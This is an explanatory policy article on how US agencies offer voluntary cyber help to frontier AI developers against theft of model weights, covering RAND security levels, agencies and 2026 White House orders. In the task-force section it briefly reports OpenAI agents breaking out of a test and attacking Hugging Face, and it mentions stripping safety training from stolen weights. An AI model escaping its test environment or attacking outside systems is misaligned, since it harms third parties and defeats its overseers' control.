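# Government threat intelligence and voluntary cyber assistance for AI developers

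## Model weights, state attackers and the agencies that offer help

Voluntary cyber assistance is government help against hackers and spies that a private company can accept, limit, end or refuse without legal penalty. In the United States, it includes briefings about foreign hacking groups, free security services and, occasionally, government sensors or staff inside the company's network. Much of it is threat intelligence, which is information defenders can use about who attacks, how and with what tools. Federal agencies built most of these arrangements for military suppliers and critical infrastructure such as the power grid. More recently, they have turned to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

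Help of this kind may not be enough. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, compared four ways of getting developers to secure their systems. It ranked voluntary collaboration last for the level of security achieved, because this approach improves only selected areas, and only at firms that choose to take part. But unlike binding standards, voluntary collaboration leaves those firms free to run their own security. The merits of this trade-off depend on what there is to steal, who wants it, and what the agencies can offer.

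### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The trained weights encode nearly everything the model can do. They take up terabytes of storage, which is a lot to smuggle out over a network but would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

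*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on protecting the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model processes). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of the network before training begins. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and a capable thief might be able to work it out from them.

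A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password. The copy runs without any contact with the developer, so the developer cannot see the prompts or cut off the user. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, examined the related case of weights that developers publish on purpose. It noted that legal takedown requests are somewhat effective against large models because these are more likely to run in commercial data centers. An intelligence service with its own data centers has no reason to comply with such a request.

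A developer's safety measures may not survive the theft of a model's weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many of the limits on what a model will do are in the weights themselves, and whoever holds the weights can change them. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI data centers, considers this a much greater loss than the intellectual property, because the thief can remove the safety training and then use the model for anything.

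RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked and could not be recalled, and cited press reports about Meta and the French firm Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible if leaks by people with authorized access are not counted as theft. Neither is much evidence that states have not stolen weights, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

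A thief may prefer the training methods to the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for these methods, which include the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times each year. A thief who steals an insight still needs chips and data to train a model, but can reuse the insight in every later model.

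Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few locked-down servers and watch for terabytes going out. An insight may be a couple of lines of code or a remark over dinner, and copies of it exist in documents, chat logs and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which insights can escape, and the study's participants rated the routes that involve people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. They mainly recommend compartmentalization, so that fewer people know the whole of anything. Protecting insights also requires protecting the weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

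Through distillation, an outsider can imitate a model without breaking in or taking its weights. The outsider sends the model many questions through its ordinary customer interface and trains another model on the replies, as US developers accuse several Chinese firms of doing. RAND includes distillation among its routes to the weights, but defending against it largely means spotting suspicious accounts and limiting how much they can ask.

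### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

The 2024 RAND report also introduced the scale that most people in this field now use. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level could probably hold off.

| Level | Attackers the level is meant to stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
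| SL1 | Amateurs, and indiscriminate attacks on no particular target | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
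| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight layers |

The same intelligence service can appear in both of the last two rows, which differ in how much priority it gives the attack. RAND describes SL4 attacks as ones that a leading state can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 attacks as the few it puts everything into. The security level a developer needs therefore depends partly on how badly a foreign government wants its models, which the developer is poorly placed to know.

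To decide which defenses belonged at each security level, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier developers and six government security specialists. The team listed 38 ways to reach the weights, in nine categories, and had the experts score how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each defense to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible. RAND was careful not to call the result a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

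Most of the 38 routes are familiar from ordinary espionage and crime. An intelligence service can bribe or threaten an employee who has access, or get its own candidate hired. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with over 500 documents on chip design. An intelligence service can also break into a supplier and get in through the software, equipment or labor that the developer buys. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on developers' security, describes a reported breach of this general kind in April 2026, when a contractor's access let unauthorized users reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group, though reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights.

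Attackers can also get in through a computer that nobody has updated. The breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

Eight of the routes are probably feasible for states but beyond amateurs, criminals and ordinary insiders. States can also reuse their tools across many operations, so attacking one more company costs them far less than it would cost a criminal starting from nothing. They can have large workforces as well. RAND cites a 2023 statement in which the FBI's director implied that China employs more than 175,000 hackers.

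Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. An agency may give a developer excellent warnings about malicious email without reducing the risk that someone bribes an engineer.

### Where developers stand on the scale

Public evidence about developers' security levels is thin and mostly informed guesswork. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated, from her own dealings with the companies, that most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 measures and some well behind. Two months later *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a policy paper, flatly asserted that no company met SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on developers' safety claims, reports that Google DeepMind says it has implemented SL2, finds that credible, and guesses that OpenAI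 is slightly above that level.

The most recent estimate is higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at broadly SL3 in 2026 and credits Anthropic with some SL4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit at the network level, while SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware.

This could reflect a year of real progress or a difference in definitions, since "SL3" can mean having RAND's listed measures in place or merely aiming at the same goal. Google DeepMind's framework uses the looser definition. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its levels follow RAND's goals and principles but leave out the concrete measures. None of these estimates is an audit, but none puts any developer's overall security at SL4, the first level meant to withstand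 routine operations by foreign intelligence services. SL5 is even further off, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) are only now drafting its requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

### The agencies

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates foreign spying inside the United States, as well as computer crime. It gets its information largely from victims, informants and equipment seized in its cases. It can ask a court for search warrants and wiretaps, and can arrest people whom federal prosecutors charge. A company may decline an FBI briefing but must comply with a warrant, and the same field office sometimes handles both. The bureau also runs InfraGard, a program that shares threat reports with companies in critical infrastructure.

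The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps defend military and classified networks. It can therefore learn of an attack from the attacker's own communications, sometimes before the victim notices. It has no police powers, and the law generally bars it from targeting Americans' communications without a court order. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center works with industry and offers free security services to the defense industrial base, meaning any company that has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. A developer with neither does not qualify, even if a foreign state wants its weights.

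The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps secure the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises private companies. It collects no foreign intelligence. Companies send it reports of incidents and weaknesses, which it analyzes, strips of names and uses to advise others. It has almost no power to compel private companies to act. It used to require high-risk chemical plants to screen their workers against the terrorist watchlist, but that program has expired.

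The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center runs an exchange through which the department and its contractors share classified and unclassified threat information. The center gives contractors indicators, which are technical traces of an attack that a defender can search for, such as a malicious address or a file's fingerprint. It does not reveal which company the indicators came from. It also examines malware and compromised machines free of charge. Like NSA's services, these are for the defense industrial base. The center does not regulate AI companies and has no general authority over them.

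### What a company cannot buy

Frontier developers can afford to buy most of what makes a company secure. Microsoft and Google employ teams to attack their own systems and find the gaps, and other developers hire outsiders to do this. Private vendors sell threat reports. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government relies too heavily on the kind of short-lived technical data that companies can often get themselves.

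A developer can study an intrusion into its own network, but it cannot lawfully tap a foreign ministry or break into a hacking group's servers to find out what the group plans next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites developers' lack of classified threat intelligence as an example of a barrier to better security. Access alone might not fix this, because agencies mostly find what they are told to look for. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest that the government review where threats to AI developers rank in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the document that guides what US intelligence collects. They also propose more use of tearlines, which are versions of classified reports that leave out sources and methods so that people without clearances can read them.

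Criminal investigation and prosecution are the second kind of help that a company cannot buy. A company can fire an employee and sue him, but only the state can search his home, demand his bank records or imprison him. These powers may deter insiders and can expose their accomplices. They do little against a hacker who works for his own government and never leaves the country, and a conviction does not recover weights that have already been copied.

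A government can also investigate people in ways that an employer cannot. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles federal security clearances, runs full background checks and then keeps monitoring cleared people against criminal, financial and terrorism databases. Only US citizens can get formal clearances, which is a serious limit in an industry that relies on foreign-born researchers. Thiergart also thinks the process is too slow for AI companies. Mitch and colleagues sketch a lighter check, which might look for ties to foreign intelligence services. It could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal authority. The agency would tell the developer what it had found, and the developer would decide whether to hire the person or restrict their access.

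## Help, visibility, influence, authority and custody told apart

An agency that vetted a developer's job candidates, as Mitch and colleagues suggest, would learn a good deal about them without gaining the power to hire or reject anyone. Knowing about a company, being able to give it orders and having its model weights are three different things, but public debate tends to call all three "access". In August 2026 NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that his agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), a trade news report, this could mean using a service that the company hosts or running the model inside a government-controlled environment. A developer can end NSA's use of a hosted service by closing its account, but cannot easily take back a model that runs on NSA's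 machines.

Five terms keep these things apart:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Help | Information, services or staff that an agency provides to make a developer more secure |
| Visibility | What an agency can observe of a developer's networks, staff or models because it is helping |
| Influence | The power of an agency's advice to change a developer's decisions without any legal order |
| Authority | A legal power to order a developer to act or refrain from acting |
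| Custody | Possession of a usable copy of the weights, or control of the keys and machines that hold them |

As defined here, visibility excludes what an agency learns by subpoena or by its own spying, because it could learn those things even about a company that had refused all help.

A briefing can help a developer without giving the government visibility into the company. An FBI agent can tell a developer's security staff that a foreign hacking group is sending fake job offers to AI engineers, and leave knowing no more about the company's network than before. The agency gains visibility once the company starts reporting back. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls sharing in both directions a well-established best practice, and it probably does make the help better.

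Visibility does not necessarily give an agency influence. Suppose an agency installs a sensor that monitors the traffic entering and leaving a developer's network, and the sensor detects a suspicious connection. The agency can warn the developer, but the sensor gives it no power to make the developer heed the warning.

Advice can have great influence without any authority behind it. If CISA advised companies to stop using a certain brand of router, every developer might do so although none had to. Something similar may happen with pre-release testing. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order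 rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. Even so, the law firm Taft tells its clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that participation may become an industry norm.

Ten days after that order, the government used authority over two models without taking custody of either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, shutting down a product with hundreds of millions of users. The statement mentions no demand for the weights and gives no indication that the government ever held a copy.

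Help, visibility, influence, authority and custody are not successive stages of an agency's involvement. An agency can give orders about a model without showing that it knows much about the model. Anthropic, for example, complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. An agency can also hold a copy of the weights without having the power to give the developer orders.

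### Hard cases

Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release (Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). An agency that tests an unreleased model by querying it on the developer's servers gains visibility into what the model can do, and might even use it for real work. But the developer can see the prompts and end the session. To get its own copy, the agency could at most try to distill one from the model's replies. One test for custody is whether the agency could keep running the model if the developer objected, and in this case it could not.

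Access of this kind can also end for reasons unrelated to the developer's wishes. In June 2026, parts of NSA lost the use of Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Because the limits came from the White House, the episode does not show how far a developer could shut out an agency on its own.

If the agency receives a copy of a model to test, it has custody of the model, whatever it has promised. The June 2 order calls for protections against untrustworthy insiders, limits on use, and nondisclosure rules. These terms restrict what agency staff may do with a model, but staff would still be able to run it. The order's wording leaves open whether "access" includes a copy.

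The developer keeps its own copy, so it shares custody rather than losing it, but a foreign state now has another place to steal the weights from. Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, recalls in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office. He adds that the NSA and the FBI have had breaches too. The developer could reduce this risk by supplying an encrypted copy on a sealed machine and keeping the only key. The agency would then have no usable copy as long as the seal held.

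Escrow is harder to classify. In an escrow arrangement, someone outside the company keeps an item and may release or use it only on agreed terms. If an agency keeps a spare encryption key while the encrypted weights stay with the developer, the agency cannot run the model, so it does not have custody, although it would as soon as it obtained the weights. If the weights load only with both the agency's key and the developer's, the agency still cannot run the model alone, but it can stop the developer from running it anywhere by withholding its key. That arrangement belongs under custody, and it lets the agency halt a model without any legal order. The test must therefore also cover whether the agency could lock the developer out of its own weights.

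When a developer rents space in a government-run data center, whether the government has custody of the model weights depends on the details of the lease and the equipment. If the developer runs its own servers there and keeps the keys and another copy of the weights elsewhere, the government is only a landlord. It can cut the power, but the developer can move. If government staff administer the servers, or the building holds the only copy, the government has custody even if the developer legally owns the weights.

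A landlord may also gain visibility that the lease does not mention. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI that describes reconstructing a small model's architecture solely from its hardware's power consumption. The attack may not work on a frontier model, but a building's operator is well placed to attempt it.

Secrecy rules can prevent a company's security staff from explaining their advice to management. For example, an agency might tell two employees with security clearances that one of the company's suppliers works for a foreign intelligence service. They may recommend dropping the supplier but may not tell their chief executive why. The agency has seen nothing inside the company and holds no model weights. It has authority over what the two employees may repeat, since they could go to prison for disclosing the information,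 but not over the choice of supplier.

The chief executive is formally free to keep the supplier, but she cannot examine the evidence or take it to an outside expert, and she can refuse only by overruling the people she hired to judge such matters. This kind of influence is the hardest to check. A tearline report she could read herself would largely solve the problem, but CSET notes that some intelligence may be too sensitive to share because sharing it could reveal sources or methods.

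### The argument for voluntary assistance

The case for voluntary assistance has five premises:

1. Developers cannot stop leading state attackers alone.
2. Government agencies have something that would help.
3. Agencies can deliver it without custody of the weights or authority over the developer.
4. It will be there when developers need it.
5. Developers remain free to refuse it.

Therefore, voluntary assistance can raise developers' security without their ceding control.

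The conclusion that security would improve is modest, because a developer could improve and still be far short of SL5. The conclusion about control goes further than the premises support, because they rule out custody and authority but do not limit visibility or influence. An agency could watch everything a developer did and give advice that nobody dared reject, and every premise might still be formally true. The argument must therefore also assume that visibility and influence do not add up to control.

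Ladish makes a strong case that developers cannot manage alone. The testers companies hire to attack their systems cannot lawfully use all the methods of a foreign state, so passing their tests proves little about SL5. He also cites RAND's estimate that the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years. He guesses that reaching SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, though he admits he has no well-calibrated estimate. If the cost is anywhere near that, a developer that paid it would fall behind competitors that did not.

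A developer may be unable to defend itself, or it may be able to but unwilling to pay. Intelligence and testing can help a developer that lacks the ability, but they do little to make an unwilling one pay, except perhaps by alarming its board about the risk.

Ladish thinks agencies can mainly offer skill in attack. An agency that regularly breaks into foreign networks can tell a developer whether its defenses would stop a comparable intelligence service. Governments can also post armed guards at data centers. Their record in defense is weaker. China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and moving from them to others, although the US government had strong reasons to protect the plans.

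The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a few days after the June order, gives some official support to the claim that agencies can help without taking control. In it, President Trump told agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The forms of help he listed, such as threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems and staff vetting, do not require an agency to hold the weights or issue orders. Several do give the agency visibility, since a joint exercise, for example, can show it where the developer is weak.

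Under the same memorandum, a developer could lose this help. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies on military and intelligence use of AI. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, including for threat intelligence sharing. Where sharing depends on a contract, a developer that repeatedly acts against these policies might therefore receive intelligence only under a temporary exception. The memorandum does not require a contract for every briefing, so the risk may be smaller than it appears.

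The law is fairly clear that developers can refuse to join the testing framework or the partnerships. The dispute is over what happens to those that refuse.

### Who rejects which premise

People who think help is enough in targeted areas can accept all five premises, and their case is strongest when they keep their claims modest. A developer has no way of discovering that an otherwise excellent job applicant reports to a foreign intelligence service. An agency that knows this can stop the infiltration with almost no effort by telling the developer, and a security audit might well have missed it. CSET points out that agencies can already share threat intelligence and security advice with AI companies, so this work need not wait for Congress. Help also leaves technical decisions with the developers, where Ladish thinks many of the best defensive engineers work.

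The weakness of voluntary help is that a thief can choose a company that has declined it. Whether help is enough therefore has to be judged for a particular route of theft at a particular company. Even CSET suggests that the highest levels of security may require a coordinated effort by several agencies.

Supporters of binding standards or military-grade protection agree that developers need the government and that it has something to offer, but they deny that it can deliver what matters without authority over developers. They accept that companies are free to refuse and see that freedom as the problem, because a warning does not oblige a company to spend money or slow its researchers down. Ladish is "very skeptical" that market incentives would suffice, even with a lot of official encouragement.

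Members of the camp disagree about how much control the government needs. Mitch and colleagues' government-enforced standards would rely on audits, inspections and penalties, which require authority but not custody. Arnold would leave low-risk models unregulated, but for the riskiest ones he wants government-audited data centers, federal clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Developers could keep the weights, but the government would have a large say in who could see them. Ladish would consider partial nationalization, which could give the government custody of the weights, although he worries about a government monopoly on such a powerful technology.

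Arnold's best argument is the comparison with nuclear facilities, where nobody would accept a security program that the operator could decline. The comparison works only if frontier models are, or soon will be, dangerous on that scale. Mitch and colleagues say the choice depends on how much risk one thinks AI poses, and a more measured view of that risk may justify voluntary arrangements.

Experience with safety pledges offers some further support. Ben Buchanan, who helped write AI companies' 2023 voluntary commitments, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that officials knew even then that pledges alone would not be enough. But companies agree to restrain themselves when they make a pledge, whereas they get something they want from a briefing, so the failure of pledges is only weak evidence about help.

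Others see security partnership as a route to government control. They reject the idea that developers remain free to refuse, and they doubt that help will stay separate from authority and custody, even if it starts out that way. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the June order "voluntary in form" but points to what it creates, including classified benchmarks run by NSA and a government-managed review before release. Once that kind of review exists and most competitors take part, a developer that stays out faces pressure to explain why.

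Voluntary promises can also become legal obligations. In September 2026 leading developers made public commitments to the White House on internal controls and outside audits. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks them. Those commitments cover how companies supervise their own models, but a developer that publicly promised to accept an agency's security help might also be punished for breaking that promise.

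The government is a large customer of AI developers as well as a helper, and it has shown that it will use its buying power to pressure them. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The defense secretary then declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), this essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* (2026) reports that President Trump also ordered agencies to cut ties with the company and that Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology.

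One clause of that memorandum could push agencies toward custody. It requires them to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer can always switch off a service it hosts. A contract can forbid this, but the surest way for an agency to satisfy the clause is to have its own copy of the model. The clause covers systems the government uses for its missions, not every model it helps to protect, though at a frontier developer these may well be the same models.

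These cases show that the government punishes some refusals, but the refusals concerned military use, so they don't show how it would treat a developer that declined a briefing or a sensor. The export control directive is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Anthropic received the order even though it had worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards. Cooperation did not prevent the order, but it does not seem to have caused it either. Anthropic believes the government issued the order because someone had told it about a way to bypass the safeguards, and officials could have used the same power against a developer that had refused all help.

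Anthropic accepted government authority in principle, writing in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise asked for clear rules and protection from political favoritism, MeriTalk reports. These positions complicate the choice between help and regulation for anyone mainly concerned with developers' independence. A developer can read a published rule and challenge it in court, which is hard to do with an informal request it does not dare refuse.

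## What the United States now offers AI developers, and through which bodies

Most of the government's current offers to AI developers come from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and a national security memorandum he signed on June 5. The administration has also planned an information-sharing center for AI since 2025, and a White House task force began work in October 2026.

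Officials call all of this "AI security", whether it means protecting AI developers from thieves or protecting everyone else, either from the developers' models or with their help. A developer can therefore take part in much "AI security" work without making its own model weights any safer.

| Arrangement | Who leads it | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships under the June 5 memorandum | Defense and Energy departments, intelligence agencies including NSA | AI developers |
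| Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse under the June 2 order | Treasury Department | Users of ordinary software, such as banks and utilities |
| AI-ISAC, the planned information-sharing center | Department of Homeland Security | Critical infrastructure, and developers to some extent |
| AI task force | Director of national intelligence | Critical infrastructure and the public |

### The partnership clause

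Section 4(c) of the White House memorandum deals directly with theft from developers. It gave the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that would help secure the country's most advanced AI. NSA was to act through its AI Security Center.

The clause lists six kinds of help that a partnership may include. Agencies could share threat intelligence, help vet staff, and improve the physical and network security of data centers. They could join developers in red-team exercises, in which friendly hackers attack a system to find its weak points. They could also take part in security research that companies cannot do alone, which might include some of the work toward SL5 that RAND thought could take five years.

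The sixth kind is technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". This could matter a lot to developers outside the defense industrial base. But the word "similar" gives the agencies wide discretion over what support to provide, and the clause does not change who qualifies for the existing programs.

The offer to help with vetting is also limited. Mitch and colleagues thought agencies would need new legal authority to screen foreign nationals, and a presidential memorandum cannot give agencies powers that Congress has not granted.

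Distillation is the only attack named in the clause. Developers can spot suspicious queries, but they may not know who is behind an account that seems to belong to an ordinary small business. An intelligence agency might know that the business is a front for a foreign AI company.

Participation is voluntary for companies, and the agencies can also decline, since partnerships "may" include each kind of help and everything depends on available funds. The memorandum creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue to get a briefing.

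The clause names neither the FBI nor CISA. It asks agencies to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable".

The clause does not require the agencies to announce partnerships or report on them publicly, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. A developer could be receiving help without the public knowing, so a lack of announcements after October 3 would be weak evidence that the agencies had missed the deadline.

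Another clause directs the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. This is close to, but not quite, what Mitch and colleagues wanted when they suggested reviewing intelligence priorities. A report on a Chinese model's capabilities would not identify which of a developer's engineers a Chinese intelligence service is trying to recruit. It might reveal a theft afterwards, if the model was suspiciously similar to an American one.

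### Gold Eagle

The June 2 White House order gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Treasury had to consult NSA, CISA and the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The White House announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on July 14. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* calls it a coordination group.

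The Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit, and patches, the updates that fix them. AI models now find vulnerabilities much faster than people used to. For example, a bank and an AI company might both run a model over the same open-source program and each find what looks like a serious flaw. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent that duplicated effort, confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and get a patch to everyone who uses the program. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes a White House official who said that engineers from industry and government would do this work together.

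It is not clear which developers belong to the group. The White House told reporters that the participants were "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies, but did not name them. Reuters reports that the group includes leading AI developers, developers of open-source AI models, and providers of essential services. The best-known models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, so these descriptions don't establish whether those companies take part.

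A developer that joins Gold Eagle mostly helps others, because its models find flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use. The developer also benefits when it runs the same software, and the LastPass breach showed how much damage one unpatched program can do. But it gets the patch on the same terms as any other user, and patches don't protect against an engineer who takes a bribe. Gold Eagle could also create a new danger, because a list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to a state attacker.

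The rest of the order does little more against theft, even though its opening section says US policy is to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". It contains three related measures, none of which makes a developer's own network harder to enter. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. Its voluntary framework for pre-release testing calls for safeguards on the models that developers show to the government. It also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which would cover a thief who attacked a developer that way.

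### The planned information-sharing center

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is an organization through which member companies exchange information about attacks. Industries such as finance, healthcare and water already have them. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security, but the plan proposed no increase in spending, according to SC Media's *AI-powered cyber defenses for critical infrastructure advanced by Trump ‘action plan’*.

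Seven months later the AI-ISAC was still a draft memo. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said in February 2026 that the memo was "pre-decisional" and that he knew of no timeline. Officials had yet to decide how far the government should lead the center and how far industry should. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen wanted to get this right so that companies would not feel they needed to create "a separate, parallel group".

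In August more than 120 technology organizations proposed something similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes their plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, in which companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, wrote in support of the plan that no widely adopted framework for sharing such failures existed, which suggests that the AI-ISAC was not yet serving that purpose. But the exchange would mainly cover AI systems that misbehave. Developers would still need a good way to warn competitors if they caught a foreign intelligence service probing the servers that hold their model weights.

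An AI-ISAC could let developers warn each other about threats, depending on its design. If one developer discovered that a recruiter approaching its engineers was a foreign agent, the others could check their own messages the same day. The Action Plan, however, refers to sharing information about AI threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to brief the government on threats they had found, so that agencies could warn other businesses about new kinds of malware or phishing.

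Developers can be a useful source of warnings because they can see how attackers use their models, sometimes before any agency can. The think tank CNAS (2026) points to a largely automated attack that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring. But such warnings protect the attackers' other targets more than they protect the developer's weights.

The plan also relies on the 2015 sharing act, which protects firms that share threat data and was due to expire in December 2026. In the meantime, developers can use CISA's existing Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which companies and agencies work together on cyber threats. CISA's playbook (2025) explains how the collaborative's members can voluntarily share information about AI risks.

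### The task force

The White House AI task force, a group of advisers, formed in early October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, in the Turkish business magazine Ekonomist, the group adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

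The task force met on November 12. Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's technology chief, described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, the broadcaster CNA reported. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

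These plans would send information from companies to the government. Much of the pressure for them came from incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies often disclosed similar incidents only weeks or months later. The officials therefore mainly want to know what developers' models have done to other people. Companies could use the same channel to report attempts to steal model weights, but CNA did not mention this in its account of the meeting.

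CISA has had no visible part in the task force, though its staff may be contributing out of public view. Geller noted its absence on October 5 in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Little had changed by November 2, when experts in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

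CISA's standing has risen and fallen all year. In May, two sources told Axios that the agency had played a secondary role in the response to the hacking abilities of Mythos and similar models (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). The June 2 order then gave CISA a role in the clearinghouse, the testing framework and the defense of civilian agencies. Three days later, the memorandum's partnership clause omitted it.

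### One agency to call

If a developer's security chief discovered that an engineer had been secretly meeting a foreign diplomat, she would probably call the FBI. If a server started sending data to an unfamiliar address that night, NSA might know who controls the address, and CISA might have seen the same malware at another company. Commerce's AI center might be testing the developer's models at the time, and Treasury runs Gold Eagle. But no single office is responsible for working out whether the engineer's meetings and the server's activity are connected.

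This is the best reason for giving developers one lead agency as their contact. Its staff could combine the separate pieces of information, and a developer's security chief would need to explain a problem only once. The staff would also get to know the company before an emergency. If a warning never arrived, it would be clear that the lead agency was responsible.

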